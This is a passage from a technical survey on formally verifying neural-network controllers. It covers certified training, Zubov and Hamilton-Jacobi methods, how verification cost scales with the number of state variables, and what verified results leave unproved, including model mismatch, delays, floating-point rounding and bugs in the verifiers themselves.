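Verification was 11 to 81 times faster, partly because CT-BaB had already done some of the work during training. The total time for training and verification rose from 1.2 to 1.5 hours for the six-variable drone, but fell from 9.0 to 2.8 hours for the eight-variable drone. That reduction depended on reusing the subdomains from training. When α,β-CROWN started from the whole box, it had not finished after 12 hours.

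The gains in volume are also smaller than they sound. In eight dimensions, a region with 164 times the volume is only about 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and it still fills about 0.1% of the box.

### Choosing where to train

Both methods fix the box before training, so the certified region can't be larger than the box, which has an area of 576 for the pendulum. Li and colleagues let the box grow during training and use a theorem by Vladimir Zubov to estimate the edge of the region of attraction.

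The idea is to follow the trajectory from a starting state x and add up its distance from the equilibrium over time. If x(t) is the state at time t, Zubov's function can take the form

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where a and p are positive constants. If the trajectory never converges, the integral is infinite and W is 1. If it converges fast enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. The region of attraction is then exactly the set where W < 1.

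For example, the system ẋ = −x + x³ converges from every state between −1 and 1. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral gives W(x) = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9 and 1 at the edge (x = 1). An ordinary Lyapunov function such as x² also falls along these trajectories, but its value at the edge differs from system to system, so the trainer cannot tell from it where the edge is.

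In the first stage, Li and colleagues train a Lyapunov network to approximate W while training the controller. They simulate each trajectory for only a short stretch, often about 50 one-millisecond steps, because simulating every trajectory until it converges would take too long. They then use the network's own value at the end to estimate the rest of the integral.

The choice of training states matters too. On the cart and pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the box, so nearly all random samples would have fallen outside it. Li and colleagues use gradient descent to collect one batch of states inside the current estimate of the region and another where the network's value is close to 1. They also periodically simulate trajectories from inside the estimate and extend the box to include the farthest states that converging trajectories reach.

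The second stage removes the remaining violations by counterexample-guided training. When Li and colleagues skipped the first stage, or replaced its sampling with random states, all their controllers for the cart and pole and the planar drone failed every check, including simulation.

They also changed the final verification so that it doesn't need a separate run for each trial level. V has to decrease at every state where its value is between two levels, c₁ and c₂. When the verifier finds a state that violates this condition, it moves the nearer level just past that state and continues. Subdomains that it has already proved stay proved, because the band between the levels only gets narrower.

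Li and colleagues then ran each method five times on each system. The table gives the average volume of the region, and its last column shows how they checked their own result.

| System | State variables | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | Two-stage method | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 71 | 488 | 2,947 | Proof |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 24 | 15 | 122 | Proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | – | 0.93 | 306 | Proof |
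| Planar drone | 6 | 2.3 | 45 | 6.6 million | Search for violations |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | – | – | 1.2 billion | Simulation |

The planar drone's region is about 150,000 times larger than CT-BaB's, but Li and colleagues did not prove that trajectories starting anywhere in it converge. They searched for violations with a strong gradient method and found none. α,β-CROWN proved only that trajectories cannot leave a smaller set, using the thin-shell check described earlier. The largest proven gain is a factor of about 330, on the cart and pole. The two-stage method produced a verifiable controller there in every run, compared with one run in five for CT-BaB.

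The comparison has other weaknesses. The older methods work in discrete time and the newer one in continuous time, so the closed loops are not identical. The repeat runs also did not always match the original results. Shi and colleagues list a region of 239 for Yang and colleagues' pendulum, but the repeat runs averaged 71. Even so, the two-stage region for the pendulum is five times as large as the entire box the older methods used, so better training inside that box could not have produced a region that large.

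Li and colleagues also compared α,β-CROWN with dReal on six two-variable problems. α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds on each, while dReal took between 114 seconds and 10.9 hours, roughly 30 to 10,000 times as long. On the cart-pole system, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal gave no answer. Shi and colleagues had verified their own cart-pole system in 2.7 seconds, but over a far smaller region and without the products that make continuous-time verification difficult.

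### Training on sets of sensor readings

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding it for good outcomes. *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) adapts it for controllers whose sensors have bounded errors. During training, the method represents all the readings a state could produce as a zonotope and passes it through the controller to compute a set that encloses all the possible actions. The loss combines the usual term that favors good actions with a penalty on the logarithm of this set's width. The controller therefore learns to respond similarly to similar readings, which keeps the enclosures small when a reachability tool follows the closed loop over time.

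CORA could verify these controllers with sensor errors up to nine times larger than it could handle for controllers trained the standard way. Wendl and colleagues also tested the more common approach of training on individual worst-case readings. The resulting controllers resisted the kind of attack used in training, but their guaranteed performance was no better than that of the standard controllers. The benefit also extends to other tools, and explains why several of them could more easily verify the robust navigation controller in the previous section.

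The simpler version of the method takes less than twice as long to train as standard reinforcement learning. The main drawback is that the controller behaves more cautiously. It kept a drone that moves only up and down at a lower speed, so the drone reached its target altitude later. When sensor errors are small or absent, the standard controller can perform better.

### Safety certificates from Hamilton-Jacobi analysis

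Hamilton-Jacobi analysis finds the states from which a system can stay safe forever. Let h(x) ≤ 0 mean that the state x satisfies the safety constraint. The value function V(x) is the largest value that h reaches on the trajectory from x, so the system stays safe exactly when V(x) ≤ 0. Traditional methods calculate V on a grid of states, which has 10¹² points for a system with six variables and 100 points per variable.

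A neural network can approximate V without a grid, but an approximation error may cause an unsafe state to be classified as safe. To rule this out, a verifier has to prove that every state with V(x) ≤ 0 also satisfies h(x) ≤ 0, which means the set is safe, and V(x⁺) ≤ 0, which means the system stays inside it. These conditions are weaker than the Lyapunov conditions because V does not have to decrease.

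In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained and verified neural value functions on nine control tasks. They found that training on counterexamples tends to shrink the certified set, sometimes until it is empty. To counter this, they search just outside the current set for states that satisfy the constraint and whose next state is in the set. These states are also safe, so they train the network to include them.

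They also train the networks to have fewer linear pieces, which speeds up the mixed-integer solver they use as a verifier. They preferred this solver to α,β-CROWN because the networks are small and have few inputs. But the solver needs piecewise linear dynamics, so they replace the closed loop with a ReLU network, and the proof applies to that network instead of the original equations.

In *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates*, Clement, Pierro and colleagues (2026) improve the search for counterexamples. They label sampled states as violating or not, then train decision trees on the labels to divide the state space into boxes. They draw training states from the boxes that seem to contain violations and check each state before using it. This covers whole regions of violations, whereas a gradient search may keep returning to the same few.

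On a six-variable robot arm, the certificate covered 70% of the truly safe states, up from 49%, and the average time for training and verification fell from 133 minutes to 29. These averages come from only three runs, and the older method's times varied enormously. On a cart and pole, the new method took 33 minutes instead of 139, but both methods covered about 45% of the safe states. Clement and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in coverage to the curved edge of the cart and pole's violating region, which boxes fit poorly.

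*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) instead proves that the network is within some ε of the true value function. Moving the threshold by ε in one direction then gives a set inside the true one, and moving it in the other direction gives a set that contains the true one. The gap between these two sets shows how far either could be from the true set.

### Does the gain last as the dimension grows?

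CT-BaB sped up verification by a factor of 18 for the pendulum, 81 for the six-variable drone and 11 for the eight-variable drone, whose certified region had also grown the most. The speed-up therefore did not fall steadily with dimension. The number of subdomains α,β-CROWN needed after training still rose steeply, from 12 for the pendulum to 154 million for the six-variable drone and 2.7 billion for the eight-variable one. Training allows wider subdomains, but their number still grows exponentially with dimension.

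Training also becomes less reliable. On the twelve-variable drone, Li and colleagues' first stage consistently produced a controller that worked in simulation, but the second stage could not remove all the violations, so there was no valid certificate for a verifier to check.

Wendl and colleagues also trained a controller for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot often used to test reinforcement learning. The training made the controller more resistant to the attacks they tried, but they could not compute a guarantee because current reachability tools do not support the robot's dynamics.

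## Where does verification break down as the number of state variables grows?

The table lists the largest completed checks and how widely the state variables range in each. Every proof in it that covers a neural controller for all time searches over at most eight variables. The results with more variables cover only a few seconds, involve no neural controller, or leave part of the claim unproved.

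| System | State variables | How widely they range | Claim | Tool | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planar drone | 6 | All 6 | Convergence | α,β-CROWN after certified training | 49 s, plus 1.5 h of training |
| Planar drone with lidar | 4, plus 4 estimation errors | All 8 | Convergence | α,β-CROWN after certified training | 0.8 h, plus 2.0 h of training |
| Robot arm | 8 | All 8 | V falls outside a ball around the equilibrium | Derivative bounds | 9.5 h |
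| Drone | 10 | Only 2 angles needed splitting | Contraction, without proof that the system stays in the region | Interval analysis | 644 s of training |
| Epidemic, no controller | 10 | All 10 | V falls at every state outside a tiny region | Hyperlyve | 77 s, including training |
| Drone | 12 | 6 within ±0.4, 6 start at zero | Reaches its altitude within 5 s | CORA | 33 s |
| Six linked drones | 72 | Positions and velocities within ±0.05 | Enclosures for 2 s, no specification | Taylor models | 0.2 s |

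For larger systems, results meant to hold for all future time lack either a neural controller or a proof. *Compositionally Verifiable Vector Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stability Analysis* (2024) certified a 20-variable system by checking its parts separately, but left the design of neural controllers to future work. *VertexCBF* (2026) learned barrier functions for systems with up to 13 variables and tested them in simulation, but did not prove them. Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, put the usual limit of deterministic proofs at about 20 variables, with or without a controller.

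### The number of subdomains

Each added variable multiplies the number of boxes that branch-and-bound may need. In tests by Wei and colleagues, going from two variables to four multiplied the GPU time by 19, from four to six by 38, and from six to eight by 68. The last increase is a factor of about 8 per variable. If that factor stayed the same, a 12-variable system would take about five years. The four systems differ in more than dimension, so this is a rough guide at best.

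Faster hardware helps little because of the same factor. A computer 1,000 times faster could handle about three more variables in the same time. Moving the check of the six-variable drone from a CPU to a GPU made it 14 times faster, which is enough for little more than one extra variable.

Replacing a slope limit with a tighter linear bound halves the exponent in the worst-case number of boxes, so a similar number of boxes can cover roughly twice as many variables. But the number still grows exponentially, and Wei and colleagues describe very large systems as a "fundamental challenge" for their method.

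Halving the slope limit of the Lyapunov function cut the robot arm's verification time from 9.5 hours to 5.1, but this saving is only apparent. Scaling a Lyapunov function down shrinks its margin along with the bounding errors, while the verifier's tolerance stays at 10⁻⁶. Wei and colleagues warn that lowering the limit further would only make the check less precise relative to the values it measures.

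### Bounds that loosen as terms combine

A verifier has to bound every nonlinear term in the condition, and the errors accumulate. If four factors multiply together and the verifier bounds each one only to within 10%, their product can be anywhere from 34% too low to 46% too high. In continuous time, V̇ is a sum with one product for every state variable, so a system with eight variables adds up eight such errors, while the margin by which the condition holds need not grow to match.

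Bhave and Khound (2026), in *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, measured how box size affects verification of a four-input neural barrier function for a simple vehicle that accelerates in a plane. The barrier condition held at 99.956% of the points they sampled, but linear bounds could prove it for only 35% of boxes with sides of 0.1, compared with 99.6% of boxes with sides of 0.00125. It takes 41 million times as many of the smaller boxes to cover the same four-dimensional region, and most of that search would go into compensating for loose bounds.

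Tightening the bounds and removing nonlinear terms from the problem both address this cause directly. For the two-link robot arm that Yarbrough and colleagues tested, computing the acceleration involves inverting a matrix that contains cosines, multiplying pairs of joint speeds and evaluating a controller with four layers of 64 neurons. α,β-CROWN bounds all this together with the Lyapunov network, which helps explain why it timed out on a function that Hyperlyve checked region by region in minutes.

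Researchers can also simplify the dynamics. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, in which a shallow ReLU network approximates the dynamics of a planar drone. This removes the sines and cosines, leaving ReLUs as the only nonlinear operations. A proof then applies to the network's approximation of the drone, and each problem in the benchmark covers only the states where V lies between two randomly chosen levels.

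### Margins that shrink to zero

Verifiers leave out a region around the equilibrium, where the margin vanishes. In high dimensions, the volume of this region is a poor measure of how much the proof omits. For the eight-variable arm, Wei and colleagues excluded a ball of radius 0.24, which fills only about 0.0003% of the box. But the joint positions range over no more than ±0.59, and one of them over only ±0.50, so the ball reaches almost halfway to that joint's limit. The proof does not establish what the arm does once it is inside the ball.

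Boxes that touch the equilibrium fail at every size, so faster hardware does not remove this difficulty, but a separate proof for the region around the equilibrium does. Close to the equilibrium, V̇ is typically at most −ar² + Kr³, where r is the distance from the equilibrium, a comes from the linear part of the dynamics and K bounds the curvature. V̇ is therefore negative when 0 < r < a/K. With a = 0.5 and K = 2, for example, the proof covers every state within 0.25 of the equilibrium without splitting the region into boxes.

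*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines the two kinds of proof. An SMT solver shows that V falls everywhere outside a small ball, so every trajectory in the certified set enters the ball in finite time. A local condition covers the inside of the ball. However, the method estimates constants in that condition from dense samples, so the proof inside the ball fails if the samples miss the largest value.

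Small margins away from the equilibrium are harder to avoid, because training stops once it finds no more violations. On the two-link arm, α,β-CROWN took 2.6 seconds to find a violation in an early version of the Lyapunov function, which failed in 545 of its linear regions. A later version failed in only one region, and finding that violation took 53 minutes. Training for a larger margin relieves this problem, which faster hardware only postpones.

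### Long horizons and frequent control steps

A reachability tool adds some error at every control step. If each step widens the enclosure by 1% relative to the true set, the enclosure is 1.6 times as wide as the true set after 50 steps and 145 times as wide after 500. The competition's drone problem has 50 steps and its cart-pole problem has 500, which helps explain why the four-variable cart-pole was harder to verify.

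Splitting the starting set into more pieces reduces the error, and faster hardware speeds this up, but the number of pieces again grows exponentially with the number of uncertain variables. Better representations of the sets, such as CORA's polynomial zonotopes, are a more lasting solution.

A Lyapunov or barrier proof checks a single step, so it avoids long horizons. But in a discrete-time Lyapunov proof, more frequent control updates leave less margin in each step. If the Lyapunov function V halves every second, it falls by 6.7% in a step of 0.1 seconds but by only 1.4% in a step of 0.02 seconds.

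### Memory

GPU memory restricts how many subdomains a verifier can process at once. The lower and upper limits of a box with eight variables take up 64 bytes in single precision. The lidar drone's 2.7 billion subdomains would fill about 170 gigabytes, or seven times the memory of the graphics card that Wei and colleagues used. The verifier also stores slopes and intermediate bounds for each subdomain it is working on. These usually take up far more space than the box.

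A verifier doesn't have to keep all its subdomains in memory at once. It can discard each subdomain once it is proved, and if it always works on the most finely split ones first, few others are waiting at any time. Memory then affects the speed of the search more than the size of the problems it can handle.

Memory can also run out for reasons unrelated to the number of state variables. dReal ran out of memory on a computer with 64 gigabytes while checking a system with only two state variables, because the Lyapunov function had three layers instead of two.

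### Why the number of state variables misleads

The cart and pole always has four state variables, yet published verification times for it range from 2.7 seconds to 21 hours, partly because the proofs cover regions of very different sizes. The 13-second proof by Wei and colleagues covers a volume of about 0.5, while the 21-hour proof by Li and colleagues covers about 300.

The structure of the equations matters as much as the number of variables. Yarbrough and colleagues trained and certified a Lyapunov function for a ten-variable epidemic model in 77 seconds, but needed 53 minutes for the two-link arm, which has four variables. The epidemic model's only nonlinear terms are products of two infection levels, and its Lyapunov function had 107 linear regions, compared with 3,010 for the arm.

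Many variables may also need little or no splitting, as with the competition's 12-variable drone and the ten-variable drone certified by Harapanahalli and colleagues. A system with 12 variables that all range widely and interact strongly would be much harder to verify than either drone.

Training can fail before verification does, because random samples land in the region of attraction less often as the number of state variables grows. Wei and colleagues found that training from random weights frequently failed on their larger systems, so they first trained the networks to imitate a classical controller designed for a linear approximation of the system. An earlier method they tried for comparison did not converge in a reasonable time on any system with four or more variables.

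### Humanoids and cameras

A humanoid robot with 30 joints has 72 state variables: a position and a speed for each joint, and another 12 for the position, orientation and motion of its body. Splitting the range of each variable once would produce 4.7 × 10²¹ boxes, which would take about 150 million years to check at a million boxes a second. The six linked drones in the table also have 72 state variables, but they started from a tiny set of states. A walking robot is also harder to verify because its dynamics change abruptly whenever a foot touches the ground.

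Even methods that learn a certificate without proving it struggle at this scale. *VertexCBF* generates training data by searching through sequences of extreme control actions. With six control inputs, each at its minimum or maximum, there are 64 choices at every step and 262,144 sequences of three steps. The method limits how many branches it follows, but according to the paper, a full humanoid model would probably still require too much computation. The paper suggests applying the method to a simplified model or to one safety-critical part of the robot.

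A machine whose controller reads camera images may have only two or three state variables, but each image has thousands of pixels. Splitting the input would be infeasible if the verifier treated every pixel as an independent unknown. Most combinations of pixel values are also not images the camera could produce. Researchers therefore train a second network to generate the image from a few variables and feed its output to the controller. The verifier can then search over those variables instead of the pixels.

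Combining the controller with an image generator exchanges a large number of inputs for a large network. TaxiNet, one such network for taxiing aircraft, has two inputs and 280,217 linear regions. Yarbrough and colleagues listed all the regions in 78 seconds, while two competing tools did not finish in an hour. This shows that the combined network can be analyzed, but it does not prove the aircraft safe. A safety proof would cover only images that the generator can produce, so it would exclude glare or a dirty lens unless the generator had learned to reproduce them.

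### Splitting the system into parts

Some large systems consist of many small ones, such as the vehicles in a convoy or the generators in a power grid. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) gives each subsystem its own Lyapunov function Vᵢ and its own controller, which uses only that subsystem's state. Together, these functions certify that the whole network is stable if each subsystem is stable enough to withstand the influence of its neighbours.

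*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) states a condition of this kind for discrete time:

Vᵢ(next step) ≤ Σⱼ γᵢⱼVⱼ(now) + ψ|dᵢ|.

The number γᵢⱼ measures how strongly subsystem j affects subsystem i, dᵢ is an outside disturbance, and ψ bounds its effect. The small-gain condition requires each subsystem's γ values to add up to at most 1 − ε, for some positive ε.

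To see that this is enough, let V be the largest of the individual Vᵢ. Every Vⱼ on the right-hand side is at most V, so each Vᵢ at the next step, and therefore the new V, is at most (1 − ε)V + ψ|d|, where |d| is the size of the largest disturbance. Without disturbances, V falls by at least a fraction ε at every step and tends to zero. With disturbances, it eventually settles at or below ψ|d|/ε.

In a convoy where each vehicle responds to the one ahead, γ might be 0.7 for the vehicle's own state and 0.2 for the state of the vehicle ahead. These sum to 0.9, so V falls by at least 10% per step, however long the convoy is. If each vehicle has two state variables, the verifier searches over four at a time, two for the vehicle and two for the one ahead. If the vehicles are identical, one check can cover every pair.

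If the influence of the vehicle ahead rises to 0.35, the sum becomes 1.05 and the condition fails. Each vehicle would still settle if the one in front did, but a lasting disturbance could grow by a factor of 0.35/0.3, or 1.17, from one vehicle to the next. After 20 vehicles, it could be 22 times as large. String stability, the property in the paper's title, rules out this kind of growth.

Splitting a system into subsystems can extend verification well beyond what a single search can handle. In the 20-variable example, dReal checked neural Lyapunov functions piece by piece, but the same approach did not scale when applied to the whole system at once. The computation each check needs depends on the size of the subsystem and the number of its neighbours, not on the total number of variables.

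The method needs weak coupling between the system's parts, and it may reject a stable system whose parts stabilise one another. Controllers that use only local information may also perform worse than one that uses all of it. A humanoid is a poor candidate because swinging an arm pushes on the torso, which pushes on the legs. If every part strongly affects every other, each check again involves nearly all the variables.

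### Carrying a certificate to new surroundings

Another way to save work is to prove a property once in a small set of coordinates and reuse the proof. For a vehicle flying among obstacles, Bhave and Khound train one barrier function on the vehicle's state relative to a single spherical obstacle, then apply it separately to every obstacle on a map. A proof in these relative coordinates would cover any number of obstacles in any arrangement.

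The transfer is valid only if the relative coordinates determine their own rate of change. Bhave and Khound call this property closure and give an example where it fails. An aircraft approaching an obstacle from below can slow its climb only by cutting thrust and letting gravity act, while one approaching from above can use its engines, which brake harder. Distance and closing speed may be identical in the two cases, and a barrier function without the direction of approach as an input would then assign both the same value.

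If the coordinates omit such information, the proof can still succeed by assuming its worst possible value. This means assuming weak braking from every direction, which makes the certified set smaller. In simulation, braking alone could have prevented a collision from each of 65 starting points below an obstacle. With a barrier that neither took direction as an input nor made the worst-case assumption, 16 of these starts ended in collision, compared with five when the barrier included direction.

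Symmetry can guarantee closure only if there are enough coordinates, and the number needed can be calculated in advance. It is the vehicle's state dimension plus the number of values that describe an obstacle, minus the number of independent symmetries. For a drone with 12 state variables and a spherical obstacle, this gives 12 + 4 − 4 = 12. The obstacle is described by three coordinates for its centre and one for its radius, and the four symmetries are moving the drone and obstacle together in three directions and rotating them together about the vertical. Nine coordinates were therefore too few, while a set of measurements taken in the drone's own frame met this requirement.

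Reusing the barrier avoids repeating the proof for every map, but the original proof for the drone still requires a search over 12 dimensions.

Bhave and Khound did not complete such a proof for any of their three systems. For the simple vehicle and the planar aircraft, they placed 2,500 boxes at random and ran the verifier on those that fell within the relevant set. It certified the barrier condition on 99.6% of the vehicle's boxes and 97.2% of the aircraft's. Each certified box is proved for every state inside it, but the boxes cover a tiny part of the space. Covering the vehicle's space with a uniform grid would take about 10¹⁴ boxes of that size. The condition also failed at 0.04% of sampled points, so no verifier could have proved it on the whole set.

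For the 12-variable drone, the condition was checked only at individual states. It held at 99.98% of sampled states near the edge of the safe set, and at 99.1% of those in which the drone was not rotating. The drone never hit an obstacle in 576 runs that started at rest on various maps, but the controller in those runs also had an uncertified safeguard, which simulated each action before the drone took it and braked when the result looked unsafe. With the barrier function alone, five of the 576 runs ended in a collision. A hand-designed barrier did equally well in these tests when combined with the longer version of the safeguard, although it classified fewer of the fast starts as safe.

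Even a complete proof would hold only while the vehicle stays within the range of states it covers, and it would assume that one control action can satisfy the conditions for all nearby obstacles at once.

### Replacing "all states" with a probability

Statistical methods scale because the number of samples they need can be independent of the state dimension. For example, if n random tests all succeed, the upper limit on the failing fraction is about 3/n, whether the system has two state variables or 200.

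But in high dimensions, a region that fills a tiny fraction of the box can still span most of each variable's range. With 72 variables, a region that fills a millionth of the box can span 83% of every range, whereas a square that fills a millionth of a two-dimensional box spans only 0.1%. A failure region that looks negligible by volume may therefore include a large part of the conditions that the robot will meet.

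*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) compares both kinds of guarantee for systems with random noise. One method proves the certificate's conditions by dividing up the state space. The other relies on samples and reached ten variables, with a confidence of 1 − 10⁻⁹ that the conditions hold outside an excluded set. That confidence accounts for the randomness of the sampling, and the result is still not a proof. The scaling test was also convenient, because its equations keep the same form as variables are added.

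Zanotta and colleagues estimate the highest value of V̇ in the region, which must be negative, instead of the failing fraction. SCORE does this in four steps:

1. Start many searches at random states and let each climb toward higher values of V̇, with random noise to help it escape from local peaks.
2. Divide the final values into groups and keep the highest from each.
3. Fit a distribution from extreme value theory to these group maxima. For a distribution of the right type, the fit implies an upper limit that no sample can exceed.
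4. Repeat the fit on resampled data to find an upper confidence bound for this limit, and accept the Lyapunov function if the bound is negative.

Insurers and engineers use the same theory to estimate the highest flood a river might produce. The method also tests how well the distribution fits, and leaves the region around the equilibrium to a separate local proof.

SCORE's confidence levels depend on its searches having explored the region thoroughly, which a finite run cannot establish. If V̇ is positive at a narrow peak that none of the searches reaches, the fitted distribution describes only the lower peaks and may still pass the test of fit. Zanotta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and call the result a conditional certificate.

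The first test used a two-variable oscillator. With the same polynomial Lyapunov function, a sum-of-squares proof certified 95% of the true region of attraction and SCORE certified 83%. The next test compared how many variables different methods could handle in ten minutes.

| Method | Most variables within 10 minutes |
|---|---|
| Network trained on Zubov's equation, SMT solver | 2 |
| Convex network, SMT solver | 2 |
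| Neural Lyapunov function, SMT solver | 10 |
| Sums of squares | 20 |
| SCORE | 500 |

The 500-variable system is linear, ẋ = Mx, and has no neural controller, so it is an easy test even though every variable affects every other. With V = xᵀPx, the rate of change is V̇ = xᵀ(MᵀP + PM)x. This is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium if every eigenvalue of the symmetric 500 × 500 matrix MᵀP + PM is negative, which an ordinary computer can check in well under a second. Solving a set of linear equations gives a suitable P whenever the system is stable, so classical methods can prove convergence from every starting state.

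A linear system is also unusually easy to search. When V is quadratic, V̇ has no misleading local maxima on the surfaces where V is constant, so a climbing search can't get stuck. SCORE's main risk is missing the global maximum, and this test hardly exercises that risk. The limit of 20 variables for sums of squares is also surprising, since a quadratic V in 20 variables needs a matrix with only 20 rows. The comparison presumably used polynomials of higher degree, which a linear system doesn't require.

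As the number of state variables grows, the fitted limit also becomes more sensitive to small errors in the fitted shape. The limit is μ − σ/ξ, where μ is a typical group maximum, σ measures the spread and ξ describes the shape of the distribution. For an ordinary rounded peak in N dimensions, ξ is −2/N. With two variables, ξ is −1 and the limit lies one σ above μ. With 500, ξ is −0.004 and the limit lies 250σ above μ, so the method has to extrapolate far beyond the sampled values. If the fit gives −0.003 instead, the estimate moves to 333σ above μ.

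## What does a "verified" result leave unproved?

A controller can fail in use even after a verifier has returned "verified". The verifier proves a theorem about equations, which may omit the real machine's friction and delays. The machine's computer also rounds numbers, and the verifier itself may contain bugs.

### Models that differ from the machine

The ARCH competition's proofs about its single pendulum do not apply to the same pendulum under Earth's gravity. The competition's model has no friction and a gravitational strength of 1. With Earth's gravity of 9.81, holding the rod at a lean of 1 radian would take a torque of 2.06 instead of 0.21.

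An engineer can allow for some modelling error by adding a bounded disturbance to the model. In the one-variable example from the earlier sections, the set |x| < 5/3 stays invariant under any disturbance of up to 1/6 per step. Suppose the real system grows by 30% per step instead of the modelled 20%. The model's error is then 0.1x, which is less than 1/6 everywhere in the set, so the state still cannot leave.

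If the real growth is 35%, the error exceeds the bound near the edge of the set. A state that starts at 1.6 moves to 1.66 and then to 1.74, which is outside the set, and keeps growing. The theorem is still true, but its assumed error bound is false. That bound has to come from measurements of the machine, and measurements can miss rare conditions just as tests can.

The assumed disturbance may also be unrealistically small. In the wheeled-robot problem that Sasaki and colleagues describe, the robot's acceleration has an unknown error of at most 0.0001. If the units are metres and seconds, a floor that slopes by one part in a thousand changes the acceleration by about 100 times that amount. JuliaReach's proof covers only errors that stay constant for the whole ten seconds.

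In the aircraft problem, the pilot can choose from up to 59,049 sequences of accelerations over ten steps, but the tools checked only two fixed strategies. The "worst" strategy always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. It may not be the most dangerous, because each choice also affects what the network advises next.

### Timing

Some proofs assume that the controller updates its commands continuously, although the real one updates them at intervals. This difference reversed the result for the competition's single pendulum. immrax verified four other problem variants under the continuous assumption, including two controllers that actually update only every half second. CORA verified all four with the correct timing, so the assumption did not change those results, but immrax's proofs alone could not have established this.

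Delay can also invalidate a proof. In the one-variable example, suppose each action arrives one step late, so the controller responds to the previous state. If the state is 0.3 for two steps in a row, it then goes to 0.06, −0.23, −0.33, −0.17, 0.13 and 0.32. It never settles, although the proof without delay guarantees convergence. The disturbance bound of 1/6 does not cover this error, because a late action can differ from the intended one by up to 1. To cover the delay, a proof must include the previous state as a second variable.

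### States and tolerances

If a machine starts outside the certified set, or a collision or a gust of wind pushes it out, the certificate guarantees nothing, though the controller may well recover.

Tolerances weaken the guarantee inside the set. In the α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues, the simplest decrease condition is V(x⁺) − V(x) < ε, where the small tolerance ε lets the check succeed at the equilibrium. Taken literally, this condition allows V to rise by almost ε at every step. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and 500 updates a second, V could rise by almost 1.8 in an hour.

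The tutorial's program uses a stronger condition, V(x⁺) < 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶. As long as the state stays in the box, V then falls until it is about 10⁻⁵. If V is the squared distance from the equilibrium, the proof guarantees only that the state comes within about 0.003 of it. An error of that size is harmless on many machines. The ball excluded around the robot arm's equilibrium is much larger, with a radius of 0.24.

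### Rounding

Most proofs treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer stores each number with a limited number of digits. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 binary digits, so each operation can be wrong by about 6 parts in 100 million. The order of operations can also change the result. Calculated from left to right in single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In double precision, or if the two large numbers cancel first, the result is 1.

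In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that violated robustness claims a complete verifier had supposedly proved. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the verified model and the running program the implementation gap.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used the sum above as a hidden switch in a network that classifies handwritten digits. The network classified 98.11% of the digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. All eight verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, failed to detect a switch of this kind.

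Other switches responded to the order of operations. With the same software on the same GPU, one network was 98.11% accurate when it processed ten images at a time and 0.11% accurate when it processed them one at a time. Every verifier detected that switch, but all of them missed a subtler one, which none of the computers in the experiment triggered.

These networks fail because they were designed to, and rounding is much less dangerous in an ordinary controller. The error in a sum of n terms, added in any order, is at most about (n − 1)u times the total of their magnitudes, where u is 6 × 10⁻⁸. For 64 terms whose magnitudes add up to 10, that is about 0.00004. A proof with a reasonable margin can tolerate this error as a disturbance, but one that relies on a margin of 10⁻⁶ cannot.

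The same formula gives an error of up to 4 for the hidden switch, whose correct value is 1. A verifier that widened every sum by this amount would not certify the network. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the exact worst order of operations is NP-hard, but a safe bound can be computed without it. They recommend verifying the network for a fixed precision and order of operations. This is more practical for a small controller on its own processor than for a large network on a shared GPU. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding for certificates that rely on slope limits.

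A more direct approach is to verify the program that runs on the machine, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 small C programs taken from neural networks. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%, so about a fifth of their answers were wrong. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

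One of the test programs computes x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid. In exact arithmetic, this function never decreases as x increases. In single precision, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never decreasing would not hold for the program.

### Verifiers that gave wrong answers

Bugs in verifiers are hard to find because nobody knows the correct answer to a difficult problem that only one tool can solve. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) solves this with networks trained to give a wrong answer at chosen inputs and correct answers around them. Each chosen input is a known counterexample, so any tool that verifies one of these problems must be wrong. The benchmark includes only the 206 counterexamples that strong gradient searches failed to find.

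α,β-CROWN verified ten of these false claims when splitting neurons, and so did NeuralSAT. Both tools use the bounding library auto_LiRPA, which mishandled average pooling, an operation that replaces each small window of an image with its average. The library assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap, and it gave no warning when they did. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou verified 29 false claims, and its developers suspect a problem in how it works with the Gurobi solver.

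Few controllers use average pooling unless they process images, so this bug probably affected few control proofs. But it shows that agreement between tools is weak evidence when they share code, and CROWN-Reach and Hyperlyve also rely on auto_LiRPA.

Rounding makes it harder to judge which tool is wrong. In the 2025 VNN-COMP competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once by checking counterexamples exactly and once by accepting those that missed a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

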